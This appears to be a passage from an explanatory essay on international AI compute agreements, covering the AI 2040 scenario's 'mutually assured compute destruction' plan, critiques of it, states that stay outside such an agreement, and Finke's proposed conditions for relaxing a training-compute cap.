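To prevent this, Plan A would put the new American computers in Mongolia, next to China, and the new Chinese ones in Canada, next to the United States. Neither owner could defend its machines there for long, and placing them close to the rival is meant to ensure that nobody has to fight a war to remove them. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its computers as it withdrew so that the other couldn't seize them, and both would return to roughly the compute they had before the deal. The scenario calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

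Critics think this would provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that valuable and exposed computers would tempt a state to seize or sabotage them first. An owner might also destroy them because of a false alarm. Nuclear powers can hide some of their weapons in submarines, but these data centres would be easy to find, so their owners would be under pressure to use them before losing them.

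The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect. A country that destroys its enemy's missiles may escape retaliation, but if China destroyed American computers in Mongolia, the United States could still destroy Chinese computers in Canada. A more worrying risk is that a government that expected to lose its computers might start a forbidden training run at once and try to get the finished model out.

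The two sides might also lose different amounts. Suppose each economy is worth 100, and losing the computers would cost the United States 20 and China 10. Triggering the destruction would then leave China with the larger economy, 90 to 80, so China might do it for reasons unrelated to AI safety. A critique on LessWrong, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, raises this possibility and argues that American leaders would reject the plan because of it. Chinese leaders, in turn, might fear an unstable American president.

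According to the same critique, Plan A has no procedure for settling disagreements before they reach that point. In one episode of the scenario, the American president and Xi Jinping bargain over a new training method, threatening and yelling at each other. One of the scenario's authors replied that the plan would still be much better than the current situation, and offered to adopt a better structure if anyone proposed one. But before putting so much of their economies within a rival's reach, governments would probably want to know how they could resolve a dispute.

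A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested destroying many of the world's AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories use. The reader estimated that a state would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train cutting-edge AI, leaving plenty of time to revive the agreement. One of the scenario's authors thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but said that a secret stock of 100,000 chips, which would give little advantage in a world full of data centres, could give a large one if there were none. The reader expected most of the hidden chips to fail within about five years.

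### States that never join

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and all three are nuclear powers or widely believed to be. The treaty survived because its members could tolerate a few more nuclear powers. Members of an AI agreement might be less tolerant of outsiders, because those who fear losing control of AI would see a single project anywhere as a danger to them.

Scher and colleagues would first offer outsiders security and access to AI infrastructure, then impose sanctions, and finally disrupt AI development that threatened everyone. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote that countries in such an agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The United States and China could probably make that threat credible to a small country, but hardly to Russia or India, which have nuclear weapons. Those states would therefore have to want to join.

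An outsider close to the frontier could also lead members to leave the agreement. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can sometimes leave a treaty after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances, even if the treaty has no exit clause. Finke considers a non-member with a realistic chance of overtaking the members a likely example of such a change.

### When the limits should end

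Members are less likely to leave if they can see how the limits will end. Finke imagines a cap on training compute that rises in steps and asks what condition should trigger each increase. Most importantly, the condition should accurately track whether the danger has really fallen, even when companies are trying hard to meet it. It should also leave states enough sovereignty, be easy to verify and have a successful precedent, in that order of importance.

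| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
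| Conditions that members agree later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Ending the limits on a fixed date would be simple, but companies that expected them to lapse would spend the time preparing to race. If the limits ended after a period without incidents, that record would be little evidence about the safety of models more powerful than the cap allowed, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose. If the limits ended only when a global project began, any state essential to the project could keep them in place by blocking it.

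Preparedness covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI. It is the only condition that Finke rates highly for accuracy, but nobody has agreed on how to measure it. Governments might reject an expert council's verdict, and a technical test can mislead. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system's safeguards, and none got harmful answers in all ten test cases. In a later public challenge, several people did so within five days.

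Finke therefore recommends a five-year cap while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on them in time, they could extend the cap by two years or end the agreement.

If they can't agree on that either, the outcome depends on whether the cap lapses or continues. If it lapses, a state that wants to race can reject every proposal. If it continues, a state that benefits from the freeze can do the same, and a rival with no lawful way to lift the cap has more reason to cheat or leave. Plan A puts the chance that its own deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%, according to Friedman. If the annual risk were constant, such a deal would have a 72% chance of lasting five years and a 27% chance of lasting 20.

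Those odds are a good reason not to plan on a cap that lasts for decades. They are a weaker reason to let it lapse automatically, because governments can lift a cap a year late but can't undo the training of a dangerous model. It would be safer to keep the cap until members agreed to raise it, with regular reviews and a right to leave after notice. But a government that became convinced AI was safe might then have to wait years for its rival to agree, or leave and restart the race.
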